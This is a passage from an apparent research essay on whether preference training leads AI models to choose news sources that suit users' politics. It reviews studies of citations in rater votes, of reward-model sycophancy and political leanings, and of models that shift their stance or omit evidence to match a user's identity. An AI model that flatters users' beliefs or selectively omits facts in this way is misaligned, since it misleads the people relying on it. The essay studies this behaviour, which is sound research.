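Users hardly ever had a chance to choose right-leaning outlets because the answers so rarely cited them. The percentages in the table imply about 300 right-leaning citations among almost 33,000 news citations in the whole dataset, and only some of those appear in the 1,534 comparisons. A choice like the one between *National Review* and *The Nation* must have been very unusual. The analysis mostly compared left-leaning outlets with centrist ones, so it provides little evidence of what a conservative would do if offered a conservative source.

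This scarcity would also limit the effect of training. Even if conservative users strongly preferred conservative outlets, models like these would produce few citations of those outlets for training to reinforce.

The labels are also a problem because they describe who shares an outlet on American Twitter, not what it publishes. By this measure the *New York Times*, CNN, NPR and the *Guardian* are all centrist, though many American conservatives would disagree. The Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC, the medical publisher BioMed Central and the website Know Your Meme are all left-leaning. RBC's popularity with American Democrats probably means nothing to a user in Moscow. Such mistakes tend to hide a real preference, because they mix outlets a user would find congenial with outlets they wouldn't.

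Only 18.7% of the platform's users were in the United States. If they cast the same share of the 1,534 votes, that comes to about 290 votes across all subjects. That is barely enough to detect the 56% preference in the earlier example, even with closely matched answers. To detect it, almost all of those votes would have had to be on political questions where the answers cited contrasting outlets, and the analyst would have needed to know each voter's political side.

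Yang's result is good evidence against a large preference that most users share, but weak evidence about preferences that differ from user to user. His data come from people choosing between answers that models gave in spring 2025, when users rarely had a partisan choice to make.

### Raters who know the literature

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which scientists compared answers about science. These raters might be expected to pay more attention to references than visitors to a public website. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 by a pool of 31 annotators with doctoral-level expertise. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

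The researchers separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with a formula known as Shannon entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of different papers an answer cites, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of its citations that go to paper *i*. An answer scores 0 if it cites one paper four times and 2 if it cites four papers once each.

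In SciArena, a lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The analysis controlled for length, content, and differences between the models that wrote the answers. In ResearchQA, diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5, though ResearchQA's small size makes these estimates less certain.

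The dislike of extra citations seems to contradict *Search Arena*, where users rewarded them. Separating the number of citations from their diversity may explain part of the difference. If two answers have equally diverse citations, the one with more is often just citing the same papers again, which an expert may find tiresome. The raters also differ. A researcher who knows the field can tell when a citation is padding, which may be hard for someone asking about an unfamiliar subject.

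Annotators in ResearchQA also noticed when a reference list didn't match the citations in the text. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than the answer it was compared with lost 10.1 points. So some raters do look at references, at least when they are experts with access to the sources and the question is in their field.

This measure of diversity counts papers and ignores what they conclude, so a preference for it does not protect against one-sided sourcing. An answer about the minimum wage that cites three studies, all of which find heavy job losses, has a diversity score of 1.58. So does an answer that cites one study finding heavy losses, one finding small losses and one finding none. A reward model that learned to favor diversity in this sense would not score the second answer higher for its diversity.

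Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four language models acting as judges, as developers often do to avoid the cost of human raters. The models could not open the sources. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chances of being preferred by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the human judges. But in ResearchQA, the effect was larger on people than on any model for which it was significant.

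The researchers then altered the reference lists in ResearchQA but left the answers unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles, or replacing publication years with false ones, made every automated judge less likely to choose the answer with the altered references, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The text of a reference can therefore affect an automated judge's choice even when the judge has no other information about the source. The experiment did not test whether the name of a magazine would have the same effect.

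### Do raters look at the sources at all?

Yang's result has a simpler possible explanation than opposite preferences cancelling out. Users may see that an answer has citations, feel reassured, and never find out where the citations lead. If so, the argument fails at an early step, whichever outlets users prefer.

The strongest experimental support comes from Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They showed 4,927 American adults the answers Google's AI search gave to nine questions about public affairs, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. Some participants saw the answers without reference links, and others saw them with links, some of which were accurate and some broken or invented. Participants rated the answers for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

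Links raised people's trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. People who saw links clicked more and spent more time on the results, but this didn't make them better at telling good references from bad.

Links significantly increased trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. A significant result for one topic and not for another doesn't establish that the effects differ. If they do, one possible reason is that people already have firm opinions on the topics in the second group, so a link can't change their trust much, though police oversight is also controversial.

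Links also raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. Li and Aral did not vary which outlets the links pointed to, so this difference reflects how people respond to having references, not whether they prefer congenial ones. But if people on one side care more about references in general, they may also care more about which outlets an answer cites. In that case, training on ratings from a balanced pool of raters would not produce a balanced result.

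In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues measured more directly whether people check citations. About 300 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. These appeared only as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%.

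Citations increased trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions, and five citations increased it no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, which is surprising if participants rarely checked them. One possible explanation is that checking a single citation can lower a participant's trust in all later answers. About 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment, and people trusted an answer less when they had checked its sources.

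Behaviour outside the laboratory looks similar. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, a user-experience study found that people rarely clicked the links inside Google's AI summaries (7.4% on desktop and 19% on phones).

If voters are this inattentive, the effect on training would be small. If raters in the earlier author-coupled example noticed the outlets in only 9.8% of comparisons, the 56% preference would fall to 50.6%. Training with a β of 5 would then raise the congenial magazine's share from 50% to only about 53%. The preference would also be hard to detect, because distinguishing 50.6% from an even split takes nearly 30,000 matched comparisons, more than twice the number of votes in *Search Arena*.

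However, most of this evidence concerns whether people open or check a source, and political preference may affect ratings even when they do neither. A conservative who sees the name *The Nation* can distrust the source without clicking on the link. Whether she sees it depends on the page's design, since bracketed numbers hide the outlet, while a sentence that begins "According to *The Nation*" makes it hard to miss. Many users of *Search Arena* apparently failed to notice that citations were irrelevant, but noticing that takes some reading, whereas noticing the publisher takes only a glance.

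The experiment by Ding and colleagues comes close to providing the information missing from the votes. The researchers asked participants how conservative they were, recorded the links and collected a trust rating for each answer. For participants who received random links, the choice of outlet did not depend on the question, which removes a common difficulty in interpreting such data. One could test whether conservatives gave higher ratings to answers with conservative links, but participants could ask about anything and few looked at the links, so the test would probably detect only a very large effect. The ratings also apply to single answers, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between two. A better dataset would record raters' politics, show them the names of the outlets, and ask them to choose between answers to political questions.

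The argument assumes that sources affect raters' choices and that the prompt contains a relevant political cue, but the evidence on attention also suggests that these two conditions tend not to occur together. WebGPT's contractors were told to examine the references, but strangers had written the questions. People who rate answers to their own questions provide the political cue, but they seem to pay little attention to sources. The risk is greatest when both conditions hold, for example when hired raters write their own political questions and are told to examine the sources, or when a product displays the names of outlets prominently and asks its users for feedback.

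Raters who ignore the sources can still reward answers that share their views, and a model trained on their ratings may then cite sources that support those views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching a user's beliefs helps predict which answer people prefer.

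## What reward models and automated judges prefer

Training can pass on any preference raters may have for congenial sources only if the reward model learns it. The best evidence on reward models concerns agreement with the user, not citations, but it shows how a bias in raters' choices gets into the reward model's scores.

### From raters' choices to the scores

Sharma and colleagues studied this in 2023 using data and a reward model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

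The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so matching the user's beliefs could raise an even chance to at most about 56%. The author-coupled minimum-wage example has the same 56% preference, and there a β of 5 raised the congenial magazine's share from 50% to 77%, so a small bias in the ratings can still matter after training.

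The researchers next wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared sycophantic replies, which argued persuasively that the user was right, with bare corrections and with corrections that explained the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may reflect a preference for explanation, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

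These sycophantic replies were unusually hard to beat because a related reward model had scored each one highest among 4,096 attempts. The percentages therefore measure how well the reward model avoids rewarding a very persuasive falsehood, and can't show how often it would reward an ordinary one.

Human raters also sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, so using independent raters doesn't remove the problem when a false answer is convincing enough.

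Optimizing against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. The selected answers were less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, repetition of the poetry mistake increased, as did the tendency to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. Knowing what a reward model favours isn't enough to predict the trained model's behaviour, which also depends on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimization.

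In a harsher test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers from it for each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the user. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

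The researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers without retraining, so its scores evidently depended on what the user had said they wanted. This result is the most useful one for the question of sources because a reward model that matched sources to users would need similar sensitivity, though to political cues instead of a request for the truth.

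Sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought that earlier training had contributed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) have since measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base model to release, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found two kinds with different origins. One kind, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had received further training. This is consistent with preference training being responsible, but the further training also included imitation of example answers, so the finding doesn't show that the reward model is the cause.

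### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps directly in 2026. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

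The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the prompt challenged an earlier answer than when it made a tentative suggestion. The proportion was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not reduce the problem, at least within that range.

The researchers then checked whether the gap predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a language model that had not written any of the 128 answers. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. This is good support for the theory's central prediction about the direction of change, and it suggests that a developer could learn something about one model's behaviour by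 measuring the reward gap on answers from other models.

But the cause of the gap is less certain. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer with different system prompts, one telling the language model to support the user and the other telling it to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers may have been warmer or more assertive as well as wrong, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that simply gives higher scores to confident, encouraging prose would show some of the same gap.

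Another possibility is that a small reward model gives a high score to the claim that muscle turns into fat because it never learned that this is false. It might then do so even if the user had expressed no opinion. Ruling this out would require scoring the same answers again with the user's belief removed or reversed. The slightly larger effect of challenges is weak evidence that pressure from the user matters, but those prompts also led to different answers.

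All these questions had answers the researchers could check, and on most prompts the reward models favoured the correction. The measurements therefore don't show how often reward models would favour a congenial source. That rate could be higher than the measured one, because accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of two equally reliable magazines, or close to zero, if raters ignored which magazine an answer quoted.

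### Political leanings that don't depend on the user

Other researchers have looked for political bias in how reward models score statements and opinions instead of citations. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three public reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

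The size and even the direction of the leaning varied by topic. The sum of the overall and topic-specific terms in the researchers' regression puts left-leaning statements ahead by about 1.4 points on climate change and 0.6 on the minimum wage, and right-leaning statements ahead by about 0.1 on taxation. The regression pools three models that may use different scales, so these figures are not comparable with the reward gaps in the earlier examples. Still, an answer that argues for a higher minimum wage might start with an advantage whatever sources it cites.

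A second experiment makes it doubtful that left-leaning raters caused this bias. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using collections of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They removed the little political content they could find. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. Differences in wording between true and false statements explained little of this except in one dataset, and the researchers could not identify the cause. A reward model can evidently acquire a political leaning without partisan raters, so a preference for *The Nation* would not show that its raters shared it.

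"Left-leaning" may also be too simple a description. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle Yang, 2025; not the Yang who analysed news citations) compared seven public reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinion and measured how far this was from each group's distribution. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Groups with more extreme ideologies, on either side, generally matched less well.

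The two studies share at least two reward models, so a different choice of models can't fully explain the contrast. Differences in method may explain more of it. If a reward model gives all the answers to a survey question similar scores, its distribution will be nearly flat, which is closer to the distribution of a divided group than to that of a group with a firm common position. That could push ideologically committed groups down the ranking even if the model leans toward one of them. Fulay and colleagues' paired statements show the direction of a lean more clearly, although another language model wrote them.

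Neither leaning is sycophancy, which would depend on who is asking. If a reward model scores an answer quoting *The Nation* 0.3 points higher than an otherwise identical answer quoting *National Review*, whoever asks, it has a fixed slant. If it matches sources to users, that lead shrinks or reverses when the restaurant owner asks. A reward model can do both, for example by giving *The Nation* a lead of 0.5 for the union organiser and 0.1 for the restaurant owner, and averaging over users would hide the difference.

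Yang also tried to steer reward models toward a particular group by describing the group in the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. This is some evidence against the idea that reward models readily adapt to a user's identity. Sharma and colleagues did change a reward model's choices by explicitly prompting it for truthful answers, but that request is easier to act on than a description of a person, from which the model must infer an opinion.

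With suitable training data, reward models can learn to take a person's opinion into account. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), the reward model received a question, one participant's written opinion and a proposed consensus statement, and predicted how much that participant would like the statement. The first round of training used only 6,639 pairs of ratings, and the model did better than simple baselines. But the researchers gave the model each rater's opinion on the exact question, a far stronger cue than the wording of a restaurant owner's query.

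A pool of raters with opposing tastes may not protect a reward model from a fixed slant either. In theory, an evenly split pool should lead the model to score both answers equally. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when raters disagreed about a pair of answers, reward models still scored the two about as far apart as when raters agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. The disagreements were not specifically political, but the finding suggests that a real reward model can firmly favour one of two answers that divided its raters.

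### How language models choose among named sources

Besides training separate reward models on people's judgments, developers use general-purpose language models to compare answers, and an outlet's name can strongly sway these automated judges. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models from six providers, including small versions of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and gave them no information about a user's politics.

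In one experiment, each model acted as a news editor and chose between two articles that reported the same event in different words. The researchers varied the outlet named above each article, using left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, including *National Review*. In a more direct version, they showed only the outlets' names and asked which had higher journalistic standards.

They calculated the percentage of comparisons each outlet won, then the standard deviation of those percentages. If a model ignored the names, each outlet would win about 50% of its comparisons, and the standard deviation would be near zero. A model that ranked the outlets in a strict order and always chose the higher one would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, close to the highest possible.

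| Model | Spread when comparing names | Spread when choosing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |

When comparing names alone, the first four models ranked the outlets almost as consistently as possible. Their preferences weakened only slightly when they had articles to read. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an outlet one standard deviation above average wins 70% of its comparisons, even though the articles report the same thing. This effect is far larger than any effect of source type on the human votes in *Search Arena*, but the models had little besides the outlet's name to judge by, and their instructions asked them to consider journalistic standards.

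The last row suggests that training can change these preferences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model but had very different spreads after further training. Khan and colleagues did not identify which part of the training caused the difference.

The next experiment used real news articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Models chose one of the three articles with the sources hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when the names were shown. They were much more likely to choose an article from a right-leaning outlet when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The swap is the strongest part of the study because it separates the outlet's reputation from the content of the article.

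Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes strengthened it. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the ranking. The researchers counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text, and Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had the reverse.

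Such preferences can be partly sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Some news outlets also have better standards than others, and the experiment can't separate justified judgments of reliability from political favouritism. It does show that source preferences can change with context, although the effect was weaker for news than for research, and the experiment varied the subject of the paper, not the politics of the reader.

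### When an automated judge replaces the raters

When an automated judge labels the training comparisons, its source preferences carry over into the reward. Human raters' opposing preferences can offset one another, but a single judge applies the same preferences to every comparison. If it picks answers citing one outlet over otherwise equal answers citing another 70% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.85. If the model initially cited both outlets equally often, a β of 5 would raise the favoured outlet's share to nearly 99%.

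Using several judges might not help much. Khan and colleagues found that whenever models had strong preferences among sources, their rankings were strongly correlated, possibly because the models had learned from much of the same web text. The preferences of such judges would be less likely to balance out than those of a politically mixed pool of raters.

Automated judges also remove one of the main obstacles to the argument, that people often ignore citations, because a language model receives the names of the sources along with everything else. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, altering the reference lists was enough to change automated judges' choices. How a source is named can matter too. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its handle on X.

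Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by other models, which would avoid raters' biases. That may be right for agreement with false beliefs, but for sources it could replace raters' weak and varied preferences with a strong and uniform one. Hiding the outlets' names from the judge would block the preference more reliably than instructing it to be fair, but the judge would lose information it needs to tell a reputable newspaper from a hoax site.

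All of this would produce the same slant for every user. A judge would reward different sources for different users only if it responded to a political cue, and the experiments with news outlets gave it none. Sharma and colleagues' tests of five AI assistants suggest it might respond to one. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. Judging an answer is a similar task, so a judge given a prompt that begins "As a conservative" could likewise give a higher score to the answer a conservative would be likely to prefer.

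An automated judge would also need to know which outlets suit the user. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) mentions a study in which GPT-4's classifications of news sources' political bias skewed slightly left compared with people's. A judge could therefore try to match the user's politics and get some of the outlets wrong. Or it could ignore the user's politics and apply its usual ranking. Replacing human raters with such a judge would reduce source-selection sycophancy but make the fixed slant worse.

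### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one reward model on the choices of left-leaning raters and another on those of right-leaning raters, then have both score answers that are identical except for the outlets they cite. No published study appears to have done this. Fulay and colleagues measured political leanings in reward models, but not how the models respond to sources. Khan and colleagues varied the sources, but they studied finished language models and did not use separate groups of raters.

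Training two reward models matters because a single model's leaning is hard to interpret. If both started from the same base model and saw the same answers, any general leftward tilt like the one that appeared after training on plain facts should affect both. Any difference in how they score *National Review* and *The Nation* would have to come from the raters or from chance, which repeated training runs could estimate. If there were no difference, the most likely explanation would be that raters' preferences among outlets are too weak, or that raters pay too little attention to citations, for a reward model to learn those preferences.

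A clear difference would show that a reward model can learn partisan preferences for sources from ratings. An ordinary reward model is trained on both groups together, so we would also need to test whether its scores change when the same question comes with a different political cue. Only then could we conclude that it can apply each group's preferences in the right context.

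## Controlled tests of how models respond to a user's politics

Researchers can test whether a model responds to a user's politics by asking it the same question repeatedly and changing only the description of the user. If the answers differ more than they would by chance, the description must be the cause. WebGPT's developers instead varied the slant of the question.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write introductions for imaginary liberal and conservative users, and followed each with a multiple-choice question on which the two groups disagree. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's politics. Models showed this tendency before any RLHF, so RLHF can't be its only cause. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the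 test doesn't show what evidence a model would offer.

### Identity and opinion as separate cues

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* measures the separate effects of a user's identity and stated opinion on 13 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with an invented news item that gave evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-wage workers' average hourly earnings rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas within a year. The models had to comment on each news item in at most 200 words, without mentioning the user's background.

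Each model commented on each news item under four conditions: the item alone, with a profile of the user, with a first-person argument for one side, or with both. The profiles came from the Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups, four leaning left, four leaning right and one in the centre. Each profile summarised one group. The profile of "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, describes their age, religion and views on abortion, and includes the share who rely heavily on Fox News for political news (74%).

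Three language models then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers averaged the scores. They defined the stance shift as

$$\Delta = \text{score with the cue} - \text{score with the news item alone}$$

If a model's comment scores +1 without a cue and its comment with a conservative profile scores +6, the shift is +5. Subtracting the first score from the second removes the model's usual leaning and any bias the judges apply equally to both comments.

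All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the profile, even when the user had given no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by as much as 9 points to the right for some profiles and 7 to the left for others. The gap between how far right and how far left identity cues moved a model was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 4.0 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

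Stated opinions had nearly the opposite pattern. The gap was 10.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 8.3 for Mistral-Small, but only 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. For Kimi-K2.5 it was −5.2, so a right-leaning argument moved its comments to the left and a left-leaning one moved them to the right. The model may have responded to the argument with the other side's case.

The paper concludes that how strongly a model responds to a user's identity does not necessarily predict how strongly it responds to the user's stated opinions. Across the thirteen models tested, however, the rank correlation between the two was −0.76, so the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion. The sample is too small to show that this holds generally. A test still needs both cues, because one using only stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi-K2.5 responds to a profile.

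The difference might be due to where the cues appeared. The profiles were in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, while the opinions were in the user's message. The researchers moved the profile to the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion to the system prompt for Llama-3.3-70B, using 30 items for each. Both effects remained statistically significant.

When the user gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 3.8 to 7.1 points depending on the model, whereas adding the separate shifts would have given 6.6 to 10.5. Some cancelling is expected when the cues conflict, but the combined effect was also smaller than the sum when they agreed. The scoring scale may explain part of this, because a comment that one cue has already moved to +8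 has little room to move further. The comparison is also imperfect because the arguments in the opinion-only condition avoided any sign of the writer's identity, while those in the combined condition were in the voice of someone from the profiled group.

In some models, the user's political identity had more influence than the opinion they had just expressed. When a user profiled as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. If a model's sources followed the same pattern, a conservative restaurant owner who argued for a higher minimum wage might get more citations to *National Review* because she is conservative. Those sources would fit a stereotype and might not match her preferences.

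The exact sizes of these combined shifts are uncertain. The judges agreed well about the stance of comments on the news item alone, but correlations between the shifts they measured fell as low as 0.38 when the prompt contained both cues. In a check of 100 of these comments, the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human volunteers. Two of the three judges were also among the models tested.

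The researchers also tested whether giving a model a political persona would make it harder for users to influence. They used the system prompt to assign left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning personas to five models. The personas changed the models' usual stance but accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far their answers shifted. Instructing a model to be a centrist may therefore change its usual stance without making it much less responsive to the user.

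### Which facts the models left out

The three judges also noted whether a comment showed "selection bias", meaning that it presented one side's facts or arguments and omitted the other's. A comment on the minimum-wage item might mention the 20% rise in earnings but not the businesses that moved away. Selection bias is the closest thing the researchers measured to a choice of sources.

Across all models and subjects, a majority of the judges found selection bias in 9% of comments on the news item alone. The rate rose to 20% when the model had a profile, 28% when it had an opinion, and 39% when it had both. These averages conceal large differences between models, as the results for the 90 economic dilemmas show:

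| Model | News item alone | With profile | With opinion | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16% | 45% | 21% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | 52% | 23% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 4% | 9% | 26% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 10% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1% | 6% | 39% | 23% |

A profile alone led the first three models to leave out one side's evidence in 40% or more of their comments. The other three left out evidence much more often in response to an opinion than to a profile. Mistral-Small omitted evidence less often with both cues than with only the opinion, possibly because the opinions in the two conditions were written differently.

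The flag doesn't record which side's evidence was missing. The models probably tended to omit facts the user would find unwelcome, since their stance usually moved toward the user's. In the opinion-only condition, stance shifts also differed significantly between flagged and unflagged comments. But Kimi-K2.5 moved against stated opinions, so we can't assume that every omission favoured the user.

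Even if every omission favoured the user, this would not show that the models would choose different sources. The researchers gave them all the evidence in a single news item, with no named outlets to choose between, and the models didn't search for or cite anything. Deciding which of two facts to mention is a different task from deciding whether to quote *National Review* or *The Nation* for the same fact. The omissions may also have followed from the models' changes in stance.

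Adding web search would make this experiment much more informative, but researchers would first have to remove the names of news outlets from the user profiles. If a model cited Fox News to a user whose profile mentions Fox News, it might only be following what looked like a stated preference. Without the names, the experiment would test whether the model could infer the preference from the user's politics.

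### Election questions and remembered opinions

Those 13 models included neither Claude nor Gemini, but an earlier and much larger experiment tested both. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 questions about the American presidential election to 12 models, most of them almost daily, from July to November 2024. They asked each question once as written and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat", "I am Hispanic" or "Explain your reasoning". This produced more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

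Because they couldn't read so many answers, the researchers used software to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. For two answers with lists *u* and *v*, they calculated the cosine distance:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and increases as they diverge. The researchers compared answers the same model gave to the same question on the same day, so that differences in news or model version would not affect the result.

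Every model was sensitive to users' demographic statements to some degree. Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude models and then GPT models. The differences were largest for questions about candidates, election events and the significance of the election. The models also gave similar answers to certain groups, and their answers to some groups were closer to those they gave users who had revealed nothing about themselves.

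Cosine distance has no political direction, so these results don't show that Democrats received more Democratic answers. An answer that added "As a Democrat, you may be interested in..." would register as different even if its facts stayed the same. Cen and colleagues found that answers to an unchanged prompt varied from day to day even with the models' randomness set to zero, and that Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the distance, including part of Gemini's apparent sensitivity, may therefore have nothing to do with the user.

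Four of the 12 models could search the web, but the analysis compared the wording of their answers, not their sources. The published answers would probably not support a good comparison of sources either. The researchers asked for no more than 100 words, and their length limit cut off many of the search-equipped models' answers before they addressed the question.

The experiment tested the models without personal histories. A chatbot with access to a user's earlier conversations may already have information about their politics before the first question. Kulp reports that Cen suggested chatbots could start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation develop from there, instead of personalizing the answer immediately.

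Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested how ChatGPT responds to a user's politics. They created one persona with views typical of Republican voters, another with views typical of Democratic voters, and a neutral one with no stated views. The political personas gave opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination but never named a party. ChatGPT received these opinions either through custom instructions, which a user writes once for all chats, or through its memory of earlier conversations. The researchers then asked eight questions about other subjects in new chats.

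ChatGPT's answers went well beyond what the personas had told it. When asked for three ways to improve America, it recommended border barriers and merit-based immigration to the Republican persona with custom instructions, although that persona had said nothing about immigration. Its suggestions to the Democratic persona included clean energy and automatic voter registration. A user's opinions on some issues can therefore affect a model's answers about others. A model would need to make the same kind of inference to guess which magazines a user trusts.

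In one question, the researchers asked for three news articles from March 2025, which is close to asking for sources. They repeated the request on a second day and received 30 articles across the three personas and two methods. They found no relation between the persona and the topics of the articles. For example, all three personas received reports about the broken ceasefire in Gaza, and both political personas received news of a moon landing.

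This is weak evidence that sources stay the same across personas. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared the articles' topics, not their outlets, and ChatGPT usually chose different stories for the same persona on the second day, which would have hidden a modest preference. A neutral request for news also gives a model little reason to consider politics. Of the six headlines about Gaza, three named Israel as having broken the ceasefire, and ChatGPT gave two of these to the Democratic persona and one to the neutral persona. Of the other three, it gave two to the Republican persona and one to the neutral persona. Six headlines are too few to tell whether this small difference was more than chance.

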